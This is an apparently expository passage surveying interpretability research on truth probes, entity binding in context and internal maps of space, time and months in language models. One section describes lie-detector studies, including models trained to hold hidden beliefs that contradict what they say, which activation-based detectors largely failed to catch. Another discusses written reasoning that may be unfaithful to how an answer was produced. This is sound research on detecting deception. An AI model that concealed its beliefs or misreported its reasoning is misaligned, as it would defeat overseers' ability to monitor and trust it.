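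The researchers also tested harder statements. A probe trained on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" transferred well to facts about cities, scoring 0.96 at layer 25. But truth directions largely failed when the network had to count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these statements scored only 0.82 on new ones. A probe trained on lists of two cities was nearly perfect on lists of that length but scored 0.57 on the longer lists. The score dropped as soon as a list had three cities. With two, the network could avoid counting by checking whether both were in the country.

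Perhaps the network hasn't finished counting by the full stop, so it can't yet mark the statement as true or false. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the networks could answer the counting questions. However, a score of 0.82 implies that the activations contain some information about the answer, and the probe from two-city lists could not read most of it. That counts against a single truth mark that works the same way for every subject. All four networks they tested showed the same pattern, but none had more than about 9 billion weights or wrote out its reasoning first, so systems that are larger or that write out their reasoning may behave differently.

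Unfamiliar wording seems to cause problems too. In *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle* (2025), Haller and colleagues corrupted the wording of statements. Poulis and colleagues report that this work also found truth probes to be more fragile than researchers had assumed. A signal that tracked propositions should survive rewording. But a person who couldn't understand a garbled sentence couldn't judge it either, so the failure is the strongest evidence against such a signal when the network can still interpret the sentence.

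### Why prediction might produce a truth direction

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selects for reproduction but has produced people who track the truth in some areas, because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking truth could likewise help a network whose only task is prediction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way this could happen. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. After a statement that the moon landing was a hoax, a network should therefore give a higher probability to the claim that the Earth is flat.

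They checked this on about 2,900 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is only indirect evidence about false claims, because annotators may label an event "false" when the article itself reports that it didn't happen.

To see whether such a pattern could produce a truth direction, they trained small transformers on artificial texts with four parts: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British" would be an example. With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A network that can tell from the first pair whether the text is truthful can predict the last item better. With a large number of possible attributes, the saving in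 bits is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit if half of the texts are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even 0.08 bits was enough for a truth direction to form. The network memorised the facts within its first 1,000 batches of training texts, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

The mechanism compares the attribute the network retrieves with the one in the text. In the simplest version, the subject adds a vector for the expected attribute, and the attribute in the text subtracts a vector for itself. If the two match, they cancel. If they differ, they leave a remainder. The network then scales the whole vector to a fixed length, say 1. Suppose the part that favours the right answer to the second question has length 3. After a true statement, the vector has no other part, so scaling reduces this length to 1. After a false statement, suppose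 the vector also has a remainder of length 4 at right angles to the useful part. The total length is then 5, and scaling reduces the useful part to 3/5, or 0.6. The network therefore predicts the second attribute less confidently after a false statement, as it should.

Ravfogel and colleagues consider this one possible mechanism and doubt that real language models work exactly this way. But Llama 3 8B behaved as the hypothesis predicts in one respect. When a statement about which languages people speak followed two false statements of the same kind, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower than when it followed two true ones. Shifting the activations towards truth tended to raise that probability again.

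### Truth, common opinion or a character's view

In these artificial texts, "true" just means "frequent in training". If most texts gave the wrong capital for a country, the same mechanism would mark the error as true. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief with their simple, uncontroversial statements. Probes also classified most of the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues implanted as true, which fits this interpretation.

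The signal may still count as a belief despite this. People who read only mistaken books would have mistaken beliefs, and a good belief detector would find them. The problem arises if the signal follows common opinion even when the network has better information. Researchers could test for this with popular misconceptions that the network reliably corrects. If it consistently answers that Rome is north of New York City, but its activations mark "New York City is north of Rome" as true, the signal probably tracks common opinion rather than the information the network uses to answer.

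The signal could also be an early trace of the network's next output. That may explain part of what probes detect at "Answer:", but not all of it. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on bare statements, with no request for a verdict. Burns and colleagues got better results from the middle layers of two networks than from the last ones, which are closer to the output. Activations can also contain distinctions that don't appear in the answers. "Lyon is a Mediterranean port" is false but could have been true, whereas "Lyon is north of itself" could not. Google's small network Gemma 3 4B often labels ordinary falsehoods as contradictions, yet a probe on its activations can separate them from impossible statements, which a truth probe doesn't do. The Gemma evidence is preliminary, since it comes from one network and 15 topics.

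The case of Alice raises a harder problem, because language models can imitate many kinds of speaker. To predict what a conspiracy theorist will say next, it helps to represent what the conspiracy theorist thinks is true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, and used them to test eight existing probes meant to flag falsehoods. Many of the probes failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the character alone.

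In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 language models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and used the models' written reasoning to confirm those beliefs. When ordinary models were prompted to lie, lie detectors worked better on the more capable ones. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Another language model that read the written reasoning still reached 82%, but partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a language model believes.

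### What a truth mark leaves open

Even if researchers found a truth direction whose signal followed a network's own judgements and ignored opinions, characters and wording, it would be at most one part of a represented judgement. The signal would have roughly the same value for "Lyon is north of Marseille" and "Cats are mammals". It would correspond to the attitude of taking something to be true, and other activations would have to specify the statement. The network would also have to connect the signal to the right statement, since its prompt may contain several, some of them false.

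It also doesn't show how the network classified the statement. Each of the three programs that answered the question about Lyon could be given a line of code that stores 1 when the program accepts a statement and 0 when it rejects one. The list would store 1 after finding a matching sentence, the map after comparing 45.8 with 43.3, and the phrase counter after adding up its tallies. A probe would find the same mark in all three. On subjects where the phrase counter was usually right, the mark's accuracy wouldn't distinguish it from the other two programs either.

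The transfer experiments suggest that something like this happens in real networks. LLaMA-2 probably doesn't store a separate answer for every pair of numbers, so it probably evaluates "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" by comparing something it represents about each number. It probably evaluates "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" by retrieving a stored translation. If a single direction marks both statements as true or false, researchers can't determine which method the network used just by finding that direction.

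A network also doesn't need a truth mark to answer an ordinary question. If a user asks where the Eiffel Tower is, the network can recall "Paris" without first considering the statement that the tower is in Paris. Burns and colleagues note that their method works only if a network actively evaluates the truth of its input, and that it isn't clear when networks do this. Ravfogel and colleagues' shift tended to make the correct language more probable, so the direction can influence recall as well as explicit verdicts. But they applied the shift when other statements came first, which made it useful for the network to keep track of truth.

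To investigate where a verdict comes from, a researcher could intervene before the network reaches it. They could repeat the test of gradually shifting Lyon southwards, but read the truth mark at the end of statements such as "Lyon is north of Nice" instead of the network's answers. If the mark depends on a map, it should change from true to false for one city at a time, as Lyon passes each of them.

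## How are facts stated in the context represented?

To mark a statement as true, a network also has to represent the statement's content. Suppose a user invents two people, types "Greg lives in Italy, Ann lives in France" and asks where Greg lives. The network has to answer from its activations, and a record of only which concepts were mentioned would be the same for "Greg lives in France, Ann lives in Italy". With five people and five countries, the same record would fit 120 one-to-one pairings. Linking each name to the right country is called binding, and explaining how a network does this is the binding problem.

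### Beakers and treasure chests

Some early work tried to decode whole situations. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied BART and T5, two networks that are small by current standards. One set of texts listed the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The researchers trained a linear probe to read each beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that first described it.

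With T5, the probe was exactly right about 75.5% of the beakers, a modest gain over the 62.7% expected from guessing that nothing had changed. It got every beaker right in only 14.3% of the texts. The probe did better on transcripts of simple adventure games with keys, doors and chests, where it recovered the complete situation 53.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for guessing that nothing had changed.

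The researchers also edited T5's activations. They used two texts about the same beakers, one ending with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other with an instruction to empty the second. They then replaced the activations for the second beaker in the first text with those from the second text. Neither text described a situation in which both beakers were empty, but 75.4% of the instructions T5 then wrote made sense if both were, up from 37.9% without the change. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), however, concluded from the predictions of such networks that they either didn't capture the state of the described world or didn't use it.

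BART and T5 can read their input in both directions, so the words that introduce a beaker can carry information about what happens to it later. Most current language models can't do this because a token can't attend to anything after it. They would have to record the changes at later tokens or work them out when asked. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on texts about seven boxes whose contents change. Probes on the final token's residual stream could not reliably recover the contents of all the boxes. The information may still be spread over many tokens, but this model doesn't seem to keep an up-to-date record of every box at the final token, where it forms its answer.

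### Binding vectors

How the network links one name to one country is better understood. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that it adds a kind of tag to both. In the example, the activations would be

*z*(Greg) = *f*(Greg) + *b*₁  *z*(Italy) = *f*(Italy) + *b*′₁

*z*(Ann) = *f*(Ann) + *b*₂  *z*(France) = *f*(France) + *b*′₂

where *f* gives the part that depends on the word, and the *b*s are binding vectors, which depend only on which pair the word belongs to. To find where Greg lives, the network looks for the country whose tag matches Greg's.

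To test this, they estimated the difference between the two tags for countries. They averaged the activations at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average at the first, so that the parts due to particular countries roughly cancelled out. They then added this difference to the activations at the first country and subtracted it from those at the second. If the hypothesis is right, this swaps the tags without changing the countries, and the network should now place Greg in France.

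LLaMA 30B behaved as predicted. Its accuracy on the original facts was at least 99% without intervention and at most 3% when the researchers swapped either the countries' tags or the names' tags. Swapping both made the tags match again and restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Changing the encoded positions of the words also made little difference, so the network was not simply choosing the country closest to the name.

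The tags partly transfer between subjects. With three people and three countries, tags taken from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for tags from the original task and about 33% for guessing. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large network they tried from two families, but they also found a question-answering task in which the network bound items differently.

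### From activations to LivesIn(Greg, Italy)

The tags made it possible to build probes that output whole statements. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, did this for Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. For the example about Greg and Ann, the method works like this:

1. A name probe checks the activations at each token against one direction for each name it covers. It reports the best match, or no name if every match is weak. Here it should find Greg and Ann.
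2. A country probe does the same for countries and finds Italy and France.
3. For each country, the method calculates how well its tag matches each name's tag, and picks the best match.
4. It outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and LivesIn(Ann, France).

The third step requires finding the binding subspace, the part of activation space that contains the tags. The researchers first moved the two pairs' tags to their midpoint, so that the network could match names to countries only at chance. They then looked for pairs of directions that restored the right answers when they shifted a name's activation along one direction and its country's activation along the other. Fifty dimensions out of 5,120 were enough. In a simplified example with two dimensions, the tags might be (2, 0) for Greg and Italy and (0, 2) for Ann and France. Multiplying the tags entry by entry and adding the products gives 4 for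 Greg and Italy but 0 for Greg and France.

Each test text gave the country, job and favourite food of two people, which makes six statements. The researchers trained the probes on sentences from a template, then tested them on short stories containing the same kinds of facts and on Spanish translations of the stories. They also put "Always answer the opposite" in front of the texts. The table shows how often each method got all six statements right.

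| Text | Probes | Asking the network | Probes, with the added instruction | Asking, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97% | 100% | 98% | 7% |
| Story | 55% | 93% | 55% | 4% |
| Spanish story | 26% | 40% | 24% | 6% |

Getting all six right is a strict test, so Feng and colleagues also divided the number of statements that were both decoded and true by the number that were decoded, true, or both. This score was 0.90 for the stories and 0.78 for the Spanish versions. When they replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the score fell to about 0.3. A method that found every attribute but couldn't match them to people would score roughly the same. If it assigned all six attributes to Greg, three statements would be right, three would be wrong, and three other true statements would be missing, for a score of 3/9.

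The added instruction changed the network's answers but hardly affected the probes, so the network still represented what the text had said. The result was similar after the researchers trained the network to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. On texts about men and women in stereotyped jobs, however, the probes were somewhat biased, though less so than the network's answers. This suggests that stereotypes can affect the binding itself.

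The probes work only for a fixed set of 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. The names include Anna but not Ann, so the name probe has no direction for Ann. More importantly, the method doesn't decode the relation. In these texts a country is always where somebody lives, so the method outputs "LivesIn" whenever it finds a country. If a story said that Greg had left Italy, or that he didn't live there, the method could easily still output that he lives in Italy.

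Matching tags are also too simple to represent some statements. They could link Lyon with Marseille, but something else would have to record which city is further north. To log a belief, as Chalmers wants, researchers would have to combine a decoded statement with something like a truth mark.

### Finding the right pair

Most of these texts described two or three people. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used up to 20 groups of linked items and tested nine networks from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 2 and 72 billion weights. They found that current networks combine three ways of finding the right item.

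The researchers use pairs of texts for which the three mechanisms predict different answers. For example, the first text might be "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" and the second "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They take the final token's activations from the run on the second text, at a layer where the network has computed what to look up but hasn't yet retrieved the answer, and insert them into the run on the first.

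- If the activations specify a position, the network should answer "jam". The second question was about the second pair, and in the first text the second pair is Joe and jam.
- If they specify a name, it should answer "ale", because that is what Ann loves in the first text.
- If they contain a direct pointer to the answer, it should be "pie".

The pointer helps the network answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" A token can't attend to later ones, so the activations at "Pete" can't encode that he loves pie. The network first has to find "pie" and then follow the pointer back to "Pete".

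The networks relied mostly on position for items at the beginning and end of the list. For items in the middle, position explained only about 20% of one small Gemma network's answers, and the network relied more on names and pointers. A formula combining all three mechanisms predicted the networks' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also separates position from name by finding a different subspace for each in the vectors that attention heads compare.

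When position led the Gemma network to a wrong answer, the answer usually came from a nearby pair. A structural model with imprecise positions would produce such errors, and Feng and Steinhardt likewise found that networks confuse tags that are close together. But the positions here reflect the order in which the text mentions people. A network that confuses the tenth person with the eleventh roughly represents their order in the prompt, but that order doesn't indicate whether the two live near each other.

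### A list or a small structure?

The facts about Greg and Ann can be written as two statements or as a structure in the logician's sense, with four objects and a relation, "lives in", that holds for (Greg, Italy) and (Ann, France). Each pair in the relation corresponds to one statement, so finding a probe that outputs the right statements doesn't show which format the network uses. For example, Belinda Li and colleagues treat what a text conveys as a set of possible situations, but their probes read it out by labelling statements true, false or unknown.

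A list of propositions and a structural model have to be updated differently when something changes. In one of their examples, a player picks up a key that was in a chest. The chest is now empty, although the text doesn't state this. If a structural model gives the key a single location, changing that location updates both where the key is and whether the chest is empty. With a list, the network has to add that the player has the key, delete that the key is in the chest, and infer that the chest is empty. Researchers could move the key by intervening on the network's activations, without changing the text, and check whether the network also treats the chest as empty.

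Another test would use several facts about each person. Suppose Greg lives in Italy, works as a nurse and likes cheese, and a researcher swaps his tag with Ann's. If the network organises facts around people, his country, job and food should pass to Ann together, whereas separately stored statements could change one at a time. There is already some evidence for organisation around people. Feng and colleagues found that when a text later calls someone "the latter", those words get the same tag as the person's name.

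A single structure would also have trouble representing unknown facts, such as whether the key fits the door, as the map did with the town of Orvane. A network that consistently distinguished "unknown" from "false" would need separate statements, several structures or some way to mark gaps.

Stories about mistaken beliefs create a similar difficulty. In the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne then moves it to a box, but Sally still thinks it is in the basket. One structure can't represent the marble in both places, so a network that keeps track of both the marble's location and Sally's belief needs one structure for each point of view, or statements labelled with who believes them.

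*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) studied how Llama and Qwen networks with 14 to 405 billion weights answer questions about characters' beliefs in stories. It describes a mechanism called a lookback, in which the network makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy acts as an address and is stored with the information that the network will need. The other acts as a pointer, which attention later uses to find the matching address. This explains how a network could retrieve what a character believes, but lookbacks would work whether the network represents the story as propositions or as a structural model.

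The network may not assemble a complete list or structure. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) used texts in which each of two objects had one colour in reality and another in a painting. At an object's own token, its colours were only slightly easier to decode than the other object's, and this advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of unrelated text. The paper concludes that networks return to the source text when a question is asked. This result and the failure to find all seven boxes' contents at the final token are better explained by a set of links that the network follows when needed than by a complete model of the scene.

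### Search results and written reasoning

Many current systems search the web or write out their reasoning before they answer. If a search returns a page containing the sentence "Lyon is north of Marseille", that sentence becomes part of the context. The system as a whole then contains an explicit statement, like the program with the list. GPT-3's success at reversing facts in its prompt suggests that systems can use facts in this form more flexibly than facts in their weights.

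A sentence retrieved into the context may have no effect on the answer, because the network may already be able to answer from its weights. To test whether the network meets Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a system use its representations, a researcher could change the retrieved sentence to "Marseille is north of Lyon" and see whether the answer changes.

Written reasoning needs the same test. Suppose a system is asked whether Lyon is further north than Marseille, and it writes that Lyon is at 45.8 degrees and Marseille at 43.3, so the answer is yes. It has written two entries from a table of latitudes and compared them, which would make the text itself a small structural model. But the network may have computed the answer before it wrote anything, in which case the reasoning is unfaithful to the process that produced the answer. A researcher can check by changing 43.3 to 47. If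 the system then concludes that Marseille is further north, its answer depends at least partly on the written numbers. If it still chooses Lyon, its answer depends on something else.

The network also has to process whatever is in its context, including its own reasoning. A search could return 20 correct statements about where people live, and the network could still answer a question about the eleventh person with the tenth person's country. A system that states facts in explicit sentences therefore still depends on how well the network binds each entity to its attributes.

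### What a network is ready to say

Written reasoning can also be incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that Anthropic's Claude models are ready to put into words, whether or not they do. For each token in the vocabulary, they measured how a small change in a layer's activations affects the chance that the model will output that token, immediately or later. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get a direction for each token. Comparing new activations with these directions produces a ranked list of words.

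In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the top words included "arithmetic", then "nine" in later layers and "seven" in layers after that. The network had apparently calculated the answer in two steps, although its output contained only the sentence about the painting.

These words also affect what the network reports. When the researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport, "Soccer" was prominent just before it answered. After they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", it said it had thought of rugby.

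The method finds concepts rather than whole propositions. "Nine" and "seven" are consistent with the thought that three squared is nine and that nine minus two is seven, but a researcher has to supply those statements. If the list for the example about Greg contained "Greg", "Ann", "Italy" and "France", a researcher couldn't tell from it who lived where. Gurnee and colleagues have extended the method to phrases of several tokens, but a phrase such as "Golden Gate Bridge" still names a single concept. The network may well represent the links between concepts somewhere else, since the part of the activations that the method describes accounts for at most 10% of their variation.

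A network can also use information that it isn't ready to put into words. When asked to continue a passage that called for an adjective, Sonnet produced one, but "adjective" didn't appear among the top words as it read the passage. When Sonnet was asked which part of speech would come next, the word did appear at several points in the same passage. A network could similarly use the latitudes of Lyon and Marseille to answer a question without any sign of them in its written reasoning or its top words.

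## Do language models form internal maps of a domain?

If a network compares the latitudes of Lyon and Marseille, researchers may be able to find those latitudes in its activations even when they never appear in its output. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for such coordinates in Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from these recordings. They did the same for 29,997 places in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. They also trained probes to predict three kinds of date: when 37,539 historical figures died, when 31,321 songs, films and books came out, and when the New York Times printed 28,389 headlines.

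The researchers used Llama-2 as its developers had released it and trained only the probes. Some later accounts, including Williams's, wrongly say that they trained the language models on texts about places and events.

They measured fit with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that gives every place the average latitude scores 0. On names left out of their training, probes of the largest Llama-2 scored 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for the United States, 0.84 for years of death, 0.89 for release dates and 0.75 for headlines. They scored only 0.36 for places in New York City, most of which are obscure. More flexible probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before a name made the predictions noticeably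 worse.

Colour words show a weaker match. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues gave BERT and two similar networks prompts containing words such as "violet" and "olive". They compared the activations with CIELAB, a system that gives every colour three coordinates based on how people perceive it. According to Williams, colours that were closer in CIELAB tended to produce more similar activations, and the correlation was modest but statistically significant.

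### Countries or cities?

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a probe could score well even if the network had no map. Suppose the activations record only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could learn from its labelled examples to predict a latitude of 47 degrees when the France direction is active and 1 degree when the Kenya direction is active. The latitudes would then be stored in the probe rather than the network, and the probe would predict the same latitude for Lyon and Marseille.

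To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probes' training. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location, so that 0 is best and 0.5 is chance. For the largest Llama-2, the average score was 0.07 when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 0.16 when it had not. The probes tended to get a missing country's relative position right but its actual coordinates wrong. The researchers called this weak evidence for a map, because the network might still have only labels for countries and larger regions.

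Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated how well country labels alone predict a place's coordinates. Assigning every place the average coordinates of its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama-2 probes achieved. Assigning every historical figure the average death year for their century gives an R² of almost exactly 1. A high score on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a network can order places within a country.

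Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama-2. If the predictions and latitudes followed a bell curve, the probe would put about 61% of pairs of places in the right order from north to south, compared with 50% for guessing. But the probe may have captured these differences poorly because its overall score depends much more on sorting countries. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear formula could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlation within countries rose to 0.55, which by the same calculation puts about 69% of pairs in the right order. The network therefore contains some geography finer than country labels, though far less than one would expect from the headline figure of 0.9.

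### What word counts contain

A probe might find rough latitudes even in the phrase counter's tallies. Static word vectors are a practical version of such tallies. Programs such as GloVe create them by giving each word a list of numbers, based on which other words occur near it in a large collection of text. The list for "Paris" is the same in every sentence, and no network processes the name before the probe reads the list.

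Barenholtz trained the same kind of probe on these vectors, using Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures. For a name with several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors. A further comparison used Wikipedia2Vec, which also provides a vector for each Wikipedia article, so Paris in France and Paris in Texas have different vectors. The table gives results for names that have an article vector.

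| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error | R² for year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
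| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Article vectors match Pythia's R² for places and come close to Llama-2's for dates. But R² depends heavily on the largest errors, and the median errors differ more clearly. Half of Llama-2's predictions fall within 758 kilometres of the true location, while for the article vectors that distance is more than three times as large. Even an error of 758 kilometres would make it hard to tell Lyon from Marseille, which are about 280 kilometres apart.

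Much of the information about location comes from ordinary vocabulary. The vectors for eastern place names are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while the vectors for western place names are closer to those for American universities such as Purdue. "Dengue" is associated with the south. No single word gives a place's coordinates, but a weighted sum can combine thousands of such hints. Louwerse and Benesh reported in 2012 that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth in a similar way.

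The article vectors had an advantage in this comparison because someone had already matched each name to the right place or person, which a language model has to do itself. The list of places also came from Wikipedia. But averaging word vectors ignores word order, so text statistics as a whole probably contain more geography than these figures suggest. The largest network Barenholtz tested is small by current standards, and larger ones may have more detailed maps.

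### Circles and curves

Language models represent some domains with other shapes. In 2025, Engels and colleagues reported that models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, and other researchers found that models place years and numbers along curves. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues also trace these shapes to word counts in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026).

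They start from a regularity in text. How often two months occur together, relative to how common each one is, depends mostly on the gap between them. December goes with January about as strongly as June goes with July. Programs that make word vectors choose them so that multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products gives roughly the strength of association between the words. Suppose each season has a strength of 2 with itself, 1 with the seasons next to it and 0 with the opposite season. These vectors fit exactly:

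| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Winter | (1, 1, 0) |
| Spring | (1, 0, 1) |
| Summer | (1, −1, 0) |
| Autumn | (1, 0, −1) |

Winter and spring give 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, and winter and summer give 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If we plot the last two numbers of each vector, the seasons are evenly spaced around a circle in the right order. The counts produced the circle without any statement that the seasons form a cycle.

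For months, the same reasoning gives month number *m* the coordinates

*a*₁cos(2π*m*/12), *a*₁sin(2π*m*/12), *a*₂cos(4π*m*/12), *a*₂sin(4π*m*/12), …

The first pair traces a circle once a year, and later pairs trace faster cycles. The *a*s shrink as the cycles get faster, so the yearly circle dominates. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, and the faster waves add ripples to it. Places form something like a curved sheet. A weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a straight scale, so a linear probe can recover a date from a curve. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of language models.

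They then deleted every count of two months occurring together. This would have emptied a list of facts relating months to one another, but the new vectors still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. (The researchers left out May because it is also a verb.) The order survived because many other words vary with the season. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August, so each month's place in the year can be recovered from how often it appears with such words. Adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of seasonal words did not produce the circle.

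The curves may also help explain a failure in Barenholtz's tests. When a probe trained on four continents had to place cities on the fifth, it did worse than guessing the average coordinates, whether it used Llama-2 or word vectors. A straight-line formula that fits one part of a curved sheet can be badly wrong on the rest, even if the sheet is orderly. The failure is therefore compatible with a map in the network's own coordinates, but we would also expect it if the network had only labels for regions.

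A network's maps may come from word counts, but the network could still use them. A captain could steer by a coastline that a mapmaker had drawn only from sailors' reports. Similarly, a network could infer latitudes from word patterns, then compare those latitudes to answer a question about Lyon.

*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale of models, proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, that runs from a look-up table through a map and an orrery (a moving mechanical model of the planets) to a simulator. The essay classes the arrangements found in word vectors as maps. It adds that such models are useful only to a user who can read them, and that nobody understands well what plays this role inside a brain or a machine. A static word vector doesn't answer questions, so it has no user unless a researcher attaches a probe. In a transformer, later layers could be the user.

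### One rule or 12,769 answers

A network that has to answer many questions about a domain could memorise every answer. Clock arithmetic is a simple case for studying when a network would do something other than memorise. Eight plus six is 14, which is 2 on a 12-hour clock. A clock with 113 numbers has 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs to add, each with one of 113 possible answers, so storing every answer separately would take about 87,000 bits.

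The alternative is to treat numbers as rotations. On the ordinary clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. The same procedure works for 113 numbers if each number *a* is at the angle α = 2π*a*/113. A network can combine two angles by multiplying their coordinates and adding or subtracting the results, since

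cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and there is a similar formula for the sine. It can then give each candidate answer *c* a score of

cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

which is 1 for the right answer. The numbers on either side of it score 0.998, so one circle barely separates them. Adding the scores from other circles, on which the numbers go around several times, makes the right answer stand out.

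*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), among others, showing that small transformers trained on this kind of addition rely on periodic representations of numbers. The rotation method has an advantage because a single rule covers all the pairs, including any that training leaves out. If the 12,769 answers were random numbers, there would be no such rule and the network would have to memorise them. Facts such as which instrument Miles Davis played are closer to the random case.

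Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What is six months after August?" by ordinary addition, rather than by rotating around the circle in which language models represent the months. August is the eighth month, so the network computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers moved the activations that carry the result into a prompt asking for an unrelated sum, the network usually output 14, sometimes 114, and never a month.

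The circle of months is present at the word "August". The network adds the numbers at the end of the question, in layer 18, but probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25. For the addition itself, the network uses circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, as one would expect for decimal numbers, and it uses the same ones for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The network can also make errors when it converts the sum to a month. On month questions that it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it had still computed the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of the tests.

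Feucht and colleagues' result shows that a decoded structure can be misleading. The circle of months matches the calendar well, but the network does this calculation with a structure that matches the number system. It may use the circle for something else, such as predicting which month a text will mention next.

### A layout from separate links

It makes sense that training finds structure when one rule covers thousands of answers. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, report that structure also appears when a model has to memorise every fact. They trained transformers from scratch on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. In their main design, many separate paths of equal length run outwards from one central point. The points have arbitrary labels, so knowing some of the links gives no clue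 to the others.

Some training examples gave the network a point and asked for one of its neighbours. These covered every link in both directions, so that the network wouldn't fail just because it had learned a link in only one direction. Other examples gave the outer end of a path and asked for the whole route from the centre. The researchers trained the network on these route questions for 75% of the paths and tested it on the rest.

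The first step out from the centre is the hardest to predict. A network that stored only a list of links would have to trace the path back from its outer end, one link at a time, before producing any output, and some paths had ten steps. Yet the networks predicted the first step of new paths with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 points, even when the route questions trained them on that step alone.

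The networks could do this because their vectors for the first and last points on a path were closer to each other than to the vectors for points on other paths. A network therefore only had to find the neighbour of the centre whose vector best matched that of the given end. The same arrangement appeared when the researchers left out the route questions and trained only on single links.

A railway line shows how separate links can determine a layout. Suppose the links are Lille–Paris, Paris–Lyon and Lyon–Marseille. We want one number for each city, with the differences between linked cities as small as possible (measured by the sum of their squares). To stop all four numbers from being the same, we require that they add up to 0 and that their squares add up to 1. The solution is

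| Lille | Paris | Lyon | Marseille |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.65 |

The numbers put the cities in order and place Lille far from Marseille, although no link joins the two. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that very simple two-layer networks learn vectors that line up with solutions of this kind, and that transformers learn a rougher version. The numbers would fit the links equally well with all their signs reversed, so a network would need another fact to determine which end is north.

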